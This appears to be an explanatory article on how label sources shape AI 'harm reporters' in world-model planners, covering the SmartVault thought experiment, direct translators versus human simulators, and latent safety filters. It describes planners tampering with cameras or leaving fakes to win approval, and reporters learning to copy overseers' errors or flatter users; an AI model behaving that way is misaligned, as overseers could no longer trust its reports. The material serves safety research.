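# Labels for training AI systems to report predicted harm: simulator state, later outcomes and human judgment

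## What a harm reporter is and where its labels come from

A harm reporter is a component of an AI system that reports whether carrying out a plan will cause a given kind of damage. It is used in systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences. Such a system has a world model, which is learned and predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions, and a planner, which searches for the sequence whose predicted consequences score best. The world model makes its predictions from an internal representation called the latent state. This is a long list of numbers, and a person cannot tell by looking at it whether, for example, a mug is about to break. The reporter turns those numbers into an answer for the planner or for an overseer, who is a person, or a system standing in for one, that judges plans or episodes and can stop them.

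Developers train a reporter on labels, which are recorded answers to the damage question for many episodes. The label source is the process that supplies these answers. It may be a simulator, a later check for damage, a person's opinion or a person pressing the emergency stop. These sources can give different answers for the same episode, and the reporter learns from whichever one its developers chose.

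### One pass from camera to decision

The pass begins with an encoder, a neural network that compresses the current camera images, o, into a latent state, z. A dynamics model then takes z and a candidate action, a, and computes the latent state that should come next:

zₜ = E(oₜ), ẑₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ), ẑₜ₊₂ = F(ẑₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁), and so on.

The hat marks a prediction. Because each predicted state goes back in as input, the model can run through a whole plan before the robot has moved. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled a dynamics model of this kind to 8 billion parameters and used it to control real robot arms. (Their F also receives earlier frames and the robot's readings of its own position.)

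The planner in that system encodes a photograph of the desired result and searches for the action sequence whose final predicted state is closest to that encoding. It uses the cross-entropy method, which draws many random action sequences, keeps the best few, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examines one released planner that draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 candidates to choose one plan. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the robot executes only the first action of the plan and then plans again from a new image.

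A typical latent world model is trained to predict the next latent state accurately. As *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) points out, this objective includes no direct supervision about physical state or safety. The latent state may encode the distance between a bumper and a wall, but no part of it is labelled as that distance. A reporter is therefore needed to identify predicted harm from the latent state.

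Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, built a small harm reporter for a two-armed robot that grasps cups, boxes, pencils and towels. A separate control program proposes a short run of actions. Shortly before the gripper is due to close, the encoder compresses three camera views into one latent state, and the dynamics model uses that state and the proposed actions to predict the state just after the gripper closes. The reporter is a logistic probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the predicted state and converts it to a probability of failure. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the robot aborts before it touches anything. In 50 live attempts at grasping a cup, the probe flagged 88% of the grasps that failed and wrongly flagged 8% of those that succeeded.

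Zheng and colleagues found that a probe separated failed from successful cup grasps better with the predicted future latent state than with only the current one. It scored 0.960 with the predicted state and 0.829 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

ContactGuard can only veto a single proposal. A reporter can also be part of the planner's search, as in *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026). A small network scores each latent state, positive for safe and negative for unsafe, and the planner accepts only plans whose predicted states score as safe, with an allowance for the model's errors. In Kim and colleagues' system, the trained component predicts how the vehicle will move, and an ordinary geometric check then determines whether that motion would hit something. In trials of parking a tractor with a trailer, screening plans this way cut the share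 that violated a safety constraint from 34.4% to zero and raised the share that parked successfully from 60.4% to 82.3%.

A reporter can read its world model's latent states correctly and still give a wrong answer, because the world model itself may be wrong. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) traces a chain from observation to internal state, predicted consequence, evaluation of the plan, and action, and assigns each failure to the earliest link that failed. For example, the latent state may omit a hazard that stood behind another object. Search makes this worse because a planner that tries thousands of plans can end up with one that scores well only because of the model's mistakes. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* documents such plans on three world models. Labels are most directly relevant to a different failure, in which the latent state contains the damage but the reporter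 leaves it out of its answer.

### Why predicted images are not enough

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to explain why people can't replace a reporter by watching a world model's video of what the cameras will show. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a huge number of actuators, which only an AI system knows how to operate. A learned predictor takes the camera feed and a possible action sequence, and outputs the video that the camera would record. People rate such videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted video would rate well.

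Some of those action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake. Another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted video is accurate in both cases, since the camera will show what looks like a diamond, and the people who watch the video will approve the plan.

Adding cameras helps up to a point. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but decline to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently capable planner may find a way around any fixed set. They also consider it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. A human guard who walks in to look is another sensor that a plan could interfere with.

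Today's latent planners have the same weakness, even when they generate no video. A planner that steers towards an encoded photograph gives its best score to whatever produces a matching latent state, and a convincing fake may match as closely as the real scene.

A reporter is attractive because the world model may already contain the missing fact. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* somebody has tampered with the camera, it must represent the tampering somehow. They therefore propose adding a second output, or "head", to the same network. Both heads share the computation that infers what is happening. The first produces the video, and the second, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

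The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a crude model that had learned only that the screen nearly always shows a diamond could predict the picture without representing the theft. For ordinary failures, though, there is direct evidence that the information is present. In *FARM*, Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) froze a robotic world model that nobody had adapted for detecting failures and trained a reporter with only 33,985 parameters on its internal states. Across seven simulated chores, such as putting a mug in a microwave, the reporter separated failed from successful attempts with a score of 0.857 on the same scale from chance to perfect. None of those failures involved deliberate concealment.

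### The direct translator and the human simulator

Even if the latent state contains the theft, a reporter can use that state in two very different ways, which Christiano and colleagues describe with a pair of Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. Given the values of some variables, we can infer probabilities for the rest.

The predictor has a net whose variables might record what occupies each point (x, y, z) in space. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the planned actions, infers everything else, and outputs the second part of the video. A person has a different net, with familiar variables such as the location of the diamond, which can be "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country".

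The *direct translator* is a reporter that answers according to what the world model predicts has happened. It maps the predictor's variables to the person's concepts. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space for the one that holds the diamond, then checks which of the person's categories that point falls under. If the point is in a robber's pack, it answers "inside a robber's pack", whatever the video shows.

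The *human simulator* is a reporter that answers as a person would after seeing the available evidence. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's net and draws the conclusion a person would draw from them. If the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal and nothing in the actions looks suspicious, it answers that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues also work the contrast out in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from the changing counts they infer objects, such as a five-cell shape that drifts diagonally. Asked for the probability that an object is at a certain place and time, the two reporters compute

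- direct translator: Σ P(w) × [1 if history w has the object's cell pattern there, otherwise 0]
- human simulator: Σ P(w) × P_human(object is there, given the counts that w would produce)

where w runs over the possible histories of the grid and P(w) is the probability that the predictor gives each one. Both sums use the same predictions. The direct translator looks at the cells, and the human simulator looks at what a person would make of the counts.

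Christiano and colleagues admit that no real network reasons with a single tidy Bayes net. They use these nets as a test case because they think a training method that fails on them can't yet be trusted on messier systems.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which gives the value the system considers most probable. A direct translator is honest in this sense, but it is truthful only as far as the world model is right. Friedl and colleagues also broaden the idea of the human simulator. A reporter can learn to predict the output of whatever process produces the labels, whether a person or a sensor, and they call such a reporter an *evaluation simulator*.

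### Notation, and four ways to produce a label

The true state of the world during an episode is s, and the observation, o, is what the cameras and other sensors record of it. The overseer's verdict, h, is 1 for damage and 0 for none, based on o and the list of actions. The recorded label, y, is the 1 or 0 that enters the training set. Finally, d(s) is 1 if damage really occurred and 0 if it did not.

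The verdict h depends on the judge's skill as well as the evidence. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to its operator, who receives all the drone's data but cannot interpret it.

For the SmartVault the possibilities look like this, provided that the world model predicts each episode correctly:

| Episode | d(s) | What o shows | h | Direct translator | Human simulator |
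|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 0 | Diamond | 0 | No damage | No damage |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | 1 | Empty pedestal | 1 | Damage | Damage |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | 1 | Diamond | 0 | Damage | No damage |
| Glare makes the pedestal look empty | 0 | Apparently empty pedestal | 1 | No damage | Damage |

The last two rows are disagreement cases, episodes in which the true outcome differs from what the overseer would conclude. The reporters give identical answers on the first two rows, so training may select either one.

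Training adjusts the reporter's parameters until its answers match y as closely as possible, usually while the world model stays fixed. Each label source is a different function that yields y:

- **Simulator state**, y = d(s): a program applies a rule for damage to the simulator's complete record of the world, as Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, did to train a latent safety filter, which overrides a robot's actions when failure looms.
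- **Later outcomes**, y = c(o′): a person or a program checks o′, the observations available once the plan has run, and the result becomes the label for the earlier moments of the episode too, as it does in FARM.
- **Human judgments**, y = h(o, a): a person looks at the recording and the actions and says whether damage occurred, which is how Christiano and colleagues imagine labelling the SmartVault's videos.
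- **Human interventions**, y = u(o₁, …, oₜ): the label is 1 if an overseer, having seen the episode only up to time t, stopped the system or took control of it, and 0 if the overseer let it run.

All four functions will normally return 1 when a cup slips and shatters in plain view. When the thief leaves a perfect fake, d(s) is 1, h is 0, and c(o′) depends on whether anyone later takes it to a jeweller.

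## How labels favour a true report or an imitation of the overseer

A reporter's training doesn't check whether labels are true. If the label for an episode is wrong, a reporter that gives the true answer scores worse than one that gives the same wrong answer as the label.

Only disagreement cases, in which the overseer would reach the wrong conclusion, can separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Since damage is a yes-or-no question, the label in each disagreement case matches exactly one of them. As long as the world model predicts every episode correctly,

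errors of the human simulator − errors of the direct translator = (disagreement cases with the true label) − (disagreement cases with the overseer's verdict as the label).

If the result is positive, training favours the direct translator. If it is negative, training favours the human simulator.

### A thousand episodes

Suppose a robot has carried out 1,000 plans. Of these, 900 did no damage, 80 did damage that the cameras show plainly, and 20 did damage that left the scene looking fine. An overseer who watches the recordings judges the first 980 correctly and gets the last 20 wrong. The number of errors that each reporter makes then depends on the labels:

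| Labels | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter that predicts the label source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers' verdicts on all 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The truth about all 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct labels for the 980 clear episodes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A sensor that detects 15 of the 20 hidden cases | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The human simulator predicts overseers' verdicts, and the direct translator predicts true labels. A sensor's labels are right on the 980 clear episodes and most of the hidden ones, so the direct translator makes 10 fewer errors in predicting them than the human simulator does. But a third reporter, which has learned which damage the sensor misses, perhaps because it happens too far away, makes no errors. It is an evaluation simulator that imitates a sensor, and it will not report damage that the sensor cannot detect.

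Even twenty errors in 1,000 can matter, because many classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is high for confident mistakes. The loss on each answer is −ln p, where p is the probability that the reporter gave to the recorded label. For a reporter that is always 99% sure, the loss is about 0.01 when its answer matches the label and 4.6 when it doesn't. Under the overseers' labels, the average loss per episode would then be 0.010 for the human simulator and 0.102 for the direct translator, about ten times as much.

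Now suppose the world model misses 10 of the 20 hidden cases, so their latent states look just like those of undamaged episodes. The direct translator then answers "no damage" for these 10 and makes 10 errors under either set of labels. The human simulator still makes 0 errors under the overseers' labels and 20 under true labels. True labels therefore still favour the direct translator, but by 10 errors instead of 20. Training on true labels also can't recover the 10 missed cases, because a reporter that reads only the latent state can't distinguish them from the 900 undamaged episodes. The best it can do is give each of these 910 episodes a 1.1% probability of damage.

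The direct translator's number of errors under the sensor's labels now depends on which hidden cases the sensor detects. If the sensor detects all 10 cases that the world model represents and 5 of the others, the direct translator makes 5 errors. If it detects only 5 of the represented cases and all 10 of the others, the direct translator makes 15 errors and ties with the human simulator. A developer also can't tell from the wrong answers alone whether a reporter missed some damage because the world model didn't represent it or because the reporter was imitating a person who didn't know about it.

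### The theorems on evaluation simulators

The distinction that Friedl and colleagues draw between truthful answers, which match the world, and honest ones separates these two kinds of miss. If A is the system's own model of the world, an answer y about a variable Y is honest when

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible value ŷ.

The direct translator's answers in the 10 cases that the world model missed are honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues compare the translator to a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen get an offside call wrong, a referee who follows them makes an honest mistake.

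Suppose a referee earns a reward for every correct call, as judged by an infallible video review. The referee should still follow the linesmen, because their call is the most likely to be right and so the most likely to earn the reward. Rewarding true answers therefore also favours honest ones, even from a system that is sometimes wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers are the same once a system is capable enough and its observations are enough to identify the truth.

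This changes when the evaluator, the person or mechanism that scores the answers, makes mistakes that the system can predict. Friedl and colleagues call mistakes *learnable* if, for some question during training, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

argmax_y Pr(E = y | observations) ≠ argmax_y Pr(Y = y | observations).

Here E is the evaluator's verdict, argmax_y gives the most probable value of y, and the observations are those available to the system. Under overseers' labels, the 20 hidden cases meet this condition if the latent state reveals the damage, because the truth is "damage" and the verdict is predictably "no damage".

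Their first theorem on the subject is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent here is any system that answers questions, including a reporter. It is robustly capable if its answers get the highest possible expected reward on every distribution of episodes under consideration. The proof starts from the training reward, which is 1 when the answer equals E and 0 otherwise, so the answer with the highest expected reward is always the most probable verdict. A learnable mistake guarantees at least one question on which that verdict differs from the answer the agent itself considers most probable. A robustly capable agent must give the verdict on that question, so it is dishonest.

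The theorem's result depends largely on how it defines capability. An agent counts as robustly capable only if it does as well as possible on the training reward, so the theorem does not cover a reporter whose training stops before it has learned the evaluator's mistakes.

The second theorem concerns labels that are perfect during training. Suppose the evaluator never errs on the training episodes but would err in some other situation. An agent that aims to state the truth and an equally capable agent that aims to state what the evaluator would conclude then both get a perfect training score, but the second agent gives false answers in the other situation. If the training procedure does not favour one equally capable agent over another, it may produce the second.

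Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are correct, the model may learn to predict the engineer's judgment, and the engineer would overlook a subtle bug in code written to deceive. In the robot example, the developers would train the reporter on the 980 clear episodes and then use it on the 20 hidden ones. The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is.

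Both theorems assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that questions refer to them unambiguously. These assumptions set aside one of the hardest parts of the problem, since a real agent's world model might have no variable that corresponds to "diamond" or "damage". The first theorem also relies on earlier work that requires the agent's answer to affect nothing except the agent's reward. A reporter meets this requirement if it scores recorded episodes, but not if its warnings make the planner choose a different plan.

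The assumption of indifference matters most for the second theorem. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Real training favours some solutions over others because of the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the length of training. The theorem would not apply if developers could show that these factors favour the direct translator. Despite its title, the paper proves that correct labels alone are insufficient, and leaves open whether they would be enough if training also favoured the direct translator.

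### Random errors and predictable ones

The error rate of a set of labels is a poor guide to which reporter they favour, because only learnable mistakes favour a reporter that copies them. If the sensor that misses five of the 20 hidden cases does so because a loose wire cuts out at random, nothing in the latent state shows when it will fail. The sensor has a 75% chance of detecting the damage in every hidden case, so the most probable label is "damage", which is also the truth. The direct translator makes five errors against these labels, and no other reporter can expect to make fewer. (A reporter that gives probabilities would learn to say 75%, which still counts as a warning if the threshold is one half.) If the sensor instead misses all damage behind the refrigerator, its errors are predictable, and a reporter that copies them matches the labels better than the direct translator does.

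Random errors can still favour the human simulator if they are common enough among the hidden cases. If the loose wire makes the sensor miss 12 of the 20 hidden cases, the direct translator disagrees with 12 labels and the human simulator disagrees with 8. The 12 wrong labels are only 1.2% of the whole data set, but they are a majority of the cases that distinguish the two reporters.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared the two kinds of error in experiments. The student was a linear probe, a simple classifier like the one that predicts failed grasps in ContactGuard. It took as input the internal features of a language model from the GPT-4 family processing science questions. A weaker supervisor with access to only some of those features supplied the labels. The student could reproduce this supervisor exactly, and it ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. It agreed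 with the supervisor substantially more often than the supervisor was right, which suggests that it had also learned the supervisor's mistakes.

The experimenters then replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random errors to one supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

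A further experiment made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student then closed only 0.2% of the gap between its supervisor and a student trained on true labels, compared with about 20% in the original tasks. Similarly, if a world model has learned to predict its overseers, a reporter could learn to copy those predictions.

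A student can learn from a flawed teacher without copying all its flaws if training stops early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a simple network in which only the last layer learns. The student learns each component of the teacher's function at a different speed, ψ, and by time t has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of that component. At t = 3, it has learned 95% of a component with ψ = 1 but only 3% of one with ψ = 0.01. If the truth lies in the fast components and most of the teacher's mistakes lie in the slow ones, a student that stops then has learned the truth and few of the mistakes. In the best case, its error is of the order of the square of the teacher's error, so 1% would become something like 0.01%. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher's whole function,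 including its mistakes.

This might not help a harm reporter much. In that analysis, the teacher makes mistakes because it has too few neurons, whereas a student may learn an overseer's mistakes very quickly. For example, "If the picture looks fine, answer that nothing broke" is a short rule that fits nearly every episode. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that models readily learn simple but undesirable rules when those rules greatly reduce the loss. In the earlier experiments with language models, students likewise learned errors much faster when the longest questions were the ones labelled wrongly, which is an easy pattern to spot, than when the errors came from a weak model.

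In an appendix on label errors, Christiano and colleagues conclude that a guarantee would, in some sense, require no systematic error at all, because the human simulator can lower its loss by copying any such error. They acknowledge that others regard this as the core obstacle, but they are more optimistic and suggest several ways to reduce the problem. Developers could penalize the reporter only when a person judges its answer to be unambiguously worse than some alternative. An AI critic could point out how the person might be mistaken, so that the person withholds judgment in doubtful cases. Developers could also look for the few labels that most influence the reporter, then recheck or discard them.

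The more labels a reporter needs to learn from, the lower their error rate must be. Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter that learns from 10,000 examples needs only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. With a billion examples, avoiding even a single error would require a rate of around one in a billion, which they think might be achievable with enough care.

In the robot example, successfully withholding doubtful judgments would leave the 20 hidden cases unlabelled. The direct translator would then make no errors instead of 20, and the human simulator would still make none. The remaining labels would all be accurate, but they would not favour either reporter.

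### How simplicity and speed settle a tie

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, the choice between them depends on the training procedure's other preferences. Developers can add a preference deliberately, through a penalty called a regulariser. The procedure then looks for the reporter r that minimises

errors(r) + λ C(r),

where C(r) measures the cost of the reporter, such as its complexity or the computation it uses, and λ sets how many errors a unit of cost is worth. If the errors are equal, the cheaper reporter wins. A large enough difference in cost can also outweigh some bad labels. With the overseers' labels, the direct translator would still win if the human simulator's extra cost were worth more than 20 errors. Christiano and colleagues call this allowance a "margin of error", and they use it to justify studying perfect data first: a procedure that reliably prefers the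 direct translator in a tie will also put up with a few mistakes.

Training tends to produce simple solutions even without an explicit penalty on complexity. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, and that far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones. It therefore matters which of the two reporters is simpler.

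At first sight, the direct translator should be simpler than the human simulator. The human simulator has to model how people reason about the whole situation, including all the connections between their concepts. The direct translator only has to locate each concept in the world model. If it answers a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, it only has to locate the few concepts relevant to that question.

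Christiano and colleagues point out that this advantage can disappear as the world model grows. The human simulator's complexity depends on people, who stay the same, while the direct translator's depends on how much the world model's concepts differ from people's. For example, if the world model represents everything as atoms or physical fields, working out how many people are in a room means translating through every level in between. That translation may be longer than a description of how a person would answer.

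In their Game of Life example, the direct translator has to store the pattern of live cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The human simulator stores the rules people expect objects to follow, and the length of these rules grows more slowly. The human simulator is therefore simpler when the objects are large enough.

Computation time could likewise favour either the human simulator or the direct translator. To answer even one question, the human simulator must reconstruct what a person would infer from the whole video. The direct translator can reuse inferences that the world model has already made, and this advantage may grow as world models improve. But the direct translator may have to consult an enormous number of variables. Christiano and colleagues imagine a world model with 10 trillion of them, where almost any question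 might involve looking at many, with a little computation for each.

A person's reasoning about the training episodes may also be easy to imitate. The human simulator would need a lot of computation only if the episodes contained hard inference problems that the world model had already solved. Hard problems that neither reporter could solve, such as reading an encrypted message shown in a video, would not help. Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that a clever choice of episodes would make the direct translator reliably faster. Several other proposed regularisers try to favour the direct translator by different means.

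In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a language model to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct, using a reward that imitated a suggestible evaluator. The model earned 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a random amount between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting it. If those amounts average 1, accepting a wrong answer earns as much on average as rejecting it. The model wrongly agreed with users at a rate of 47.4% before training and 47.9% after ordinary training on this reward, which gave it little incentive to change.

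Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of training only on clear cases, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe on a language model's internal states, using correct labels for very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder questions. They also tested methods that use no labels. One task was to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they changed the tense of a solution instead, most methods stayed within two points of their original accuracy.

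Canavan and colleagues suggest that these methods tend to pick out whichever feature is most prominent in the model's internal state. When they asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, almost every method's answers tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. A character's agreement is similar to an overseer's verdict, so the result is a bad sign for reporters trained only on easy cases. The evidence is indirect, though, because the models tested were language models reading text, not world models used for planning.

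The same labels can also produce different results on different models. Canavan and colleagues used the probe trained on number comparisons to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones. It scored 0.87 on the larger of two Llama models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.67 on the smaller one, although another method, trained on a balanced, unlabelled set of commands, reached 0.75 there.

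## Labels from the full state of a simulator

Developers label simulator episodes with a damage rule, a short program that reads the simulator's record of every object's position and speed and the forces between objects. The rule does not use the rendered images, so a plan that produces a reassuring picture does not change the label. The reporter has to predict the label from the latent state alone. The simulator's record is a form of privileged state, information that developers have when they make labels but the deployed system and its overseers lack.

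### From a damage rule to a trained reporter

Many damage rules are one-line tests. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, a robot lifts a green block from between two red ones, and a red block counts as fallen once it is within 1 radian (about 57°) of the ground plane. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) took failure labels from four simulators, with rules such as a humanoid's hand touching a bowl or two vehicles colliding. In the household simulator OmniGibson, an object is "burnt" if it has ever reached a set temperature (Stanford, *object states*), but "on fire" only while it is at or above its ignition temperature (Stanford, *on fire*). After the object cools, "burnt" is still 1 but "on fire" is 0.

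Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, wrote more general rules. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever a force, a temperature or a liquid exceeds what it can tolerate. For forces, the program adds up the contact forces along the object's acceleration, F∥, which are typical of a knock, and those at right angles to it, F⊥, which are typical of a squeeze. It then computes

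load = αF∥ + βF⊥, damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0).

The user sets α, β, Λ and the threshold. Suppose a paper cup has α = 1, β = 2, Λ = 5 and a threshold of 10. A knock of 8 newtons gives a load of 8 and does no damage. A squeeze of 8 newtons gives a load of 16 and removes 30 points of health at every time step, which destroys the cup in four steps. A developer who wants a yes-or-no label must also choose how much lost health counts as damage.

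The next step is to train a failure classifier, ℓ, which is a harm reporter that gives each latent state a score, positive for safe and negative for failed. Nakamura and colleagues trained theirs with a hinge loss:

L = (1/N_safe) Σ max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + (1/N_fail) Σ max(0, δ + ℓ(z)).

The first sum runs over the states that the rule labelled safe and the second over those it labelled as failures. With δ = 1, a safe state with a score of 1.4 adds nothing to the first sum, a score of 0.3 adds 0.7, and a score of −0.5 adds 1.5. Without the margin δ, the classifier could reduce the loss to zero by scoring every state zero.

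Each class has its own average, so failures still affect the loss when safe states far outnumber them. If 100 of 1,000 states are failures, a mistake on a failure adds nine times as much to the loss as the same mistake on a safe state. True labels already favor the direct translator over the human simulator, and this weighting increases the advantage because the human simulator's mistakes on hidden damage are all in the failure class.

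### Latent safety filters

A classifier that recognises a fallen block gives its warning too late to prevent the fall. A latent safety filter therefore also learns a value function, V, which looks ahead through the world model:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. V is negative if damage has already happened or if every available course of action leads to it. The filter lets the robot's own controller act as long as V of the predicted next state stays above a small threshold. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest V.

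Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. They recorded 2,000 runs with random steering and used the car's true position to label whether each image showed a collision. The world model compressed each image, together with the car's heading, into 544 numbers. The car's true state has only three numbers (two for position and one for heading), so they could also compute on a fine grid from which states a collision was unavoidable.

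The filter that worked from images closely matched this exact solution, with an F1 score of 0.984 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.987 for a filter trained directly on the true state. It wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as doomed. When started from 250 states in which a collision was still avoidable, it avoided a collision from 240 of them, and the filter with the true state avoided one from 246.

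In the block task, the robot was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not to topple them. In one run, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the unfiltered controller toppled a block in 36% and the filtered controller in 20%. The filtered controller completed the task in the other 80%.

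Both experiments show that a reporter can learn a rule defined on privileged state when its only input is latent states. But a person watching the images could also see a collision or a fallen block, so there were few or no cases where a direct translator and a human simulator would disagree. The experiments therefore do not show which of the two the reporter is.

An accurate classifier also doesn't guarantee a good filter. In Tabbara and colleagues' comparison, classifiers built on image features from the vision model DINO were among the most accurate in three tasks, but filters built on the same features were not the safest in any of them.

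### Wax, rice and two kinds of gap

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, took the same approach to a real robot and a danger that an ordinary camera barely shows. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72 °C. An infrared camera on its wrist played the part of the simulator's record. Whenever the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75, which corresponds to 72 °C, a program labelled the moment a failure. (Unlike a simulator's record, an infrared camera is a physical sensor that a plan could fool.)

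The researchers recorded 180 runs and trained two world models, one on colour images only and one on colour and infrared images. The failure labels for both came from the infrared camera. The robot's ordinary controller held the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared images always lifted the pan, while the filter with only colour images failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

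The failure came from what Kim and colleagues call an *estimation gap*, not from bad labels. The current observations are not enough to determine whether the system is violating a safety constraint now. A colour image of hot wax looks much like one of overheated wax until some of the wax has visibly melted. During training, the classifier's loss could adjust the whole world model, but labels can't make an encoder extract the temperature from input that has little information about it.

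To measure such a gap, Kim and colleagues estimated the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y,

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Y | X) is what remains once X is known. Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. In practice, they trained a linear probe on the encoded observation and used its errors to calculate a lower bound on this share.

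| Task and observation | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

With the colour camera, a probe predicts the labels for the wax with a balanced accuracy of only 0.626, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Balanced accuracy gives safe and failed moments equal weight. Plain accuracy is much higher, at 87%, because most moments are safe and a probe that nearly always answers "safe" is usually right.

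The rice results in the table come from a second task, in which the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A moment counted as a failure if more than five grains had visibly spilled. The colour camera scores 0.962 because it shows a spill once it happens, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. Kim and colleagues call this a *prediction gap*, meaning that failures are observable when they occur but can't be predicted reliably from the available observations.

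One world model was trained on colour images alone, and another also received readings from a touch sensor in the gripper. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake only once.

A direct translator would not help with either gap, because the world model does not represent the temperature of the wax or the contents of the bottle.

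### Training with a sensor that the robot will not have

Kim and colleagues then trained a third world model for the wax. It received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images, so the infrared camera was needed only during training. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

This training improved the model's predictions of the consequences of actions. Given three moments of history and a planned sequence of actions, the colour-only model predicted safety 16 steps ahead with an F1 score of 0.899. Infrared reconstruction raised this to 0.943, and infrared input raised it to 0.986. The colour images did not become more informative. Once encoded, they removed 0.15 of the uncertainty, slightly less than before the training.

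The colour-only model often predicted that the wax would overheat even if the robot lifted the pan. A filter that predicts failure either way may correctly intervene, but it has no basis for choosing to lift the pan. The model trained to reconstruct infrared images learned that lifting reduces the danger, but it still couldn't determine how close the wax was to overheating. Its filter intervened at an average infrared brightness of 0.522, compared with 0.695 for the filter with infrared input and 0.75 for an actual failure.

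For a harm reporter, this suggests training the world model to predict privileged state, as well as using that state for labels. In the wax experiment, the robot still burned the wax when infrared was used only for labels, and infrared prediction targets fixed most of the problem. However, Kim and colleagues could not tell whether the benefit came from a better latent state or better predictions of how it changes.

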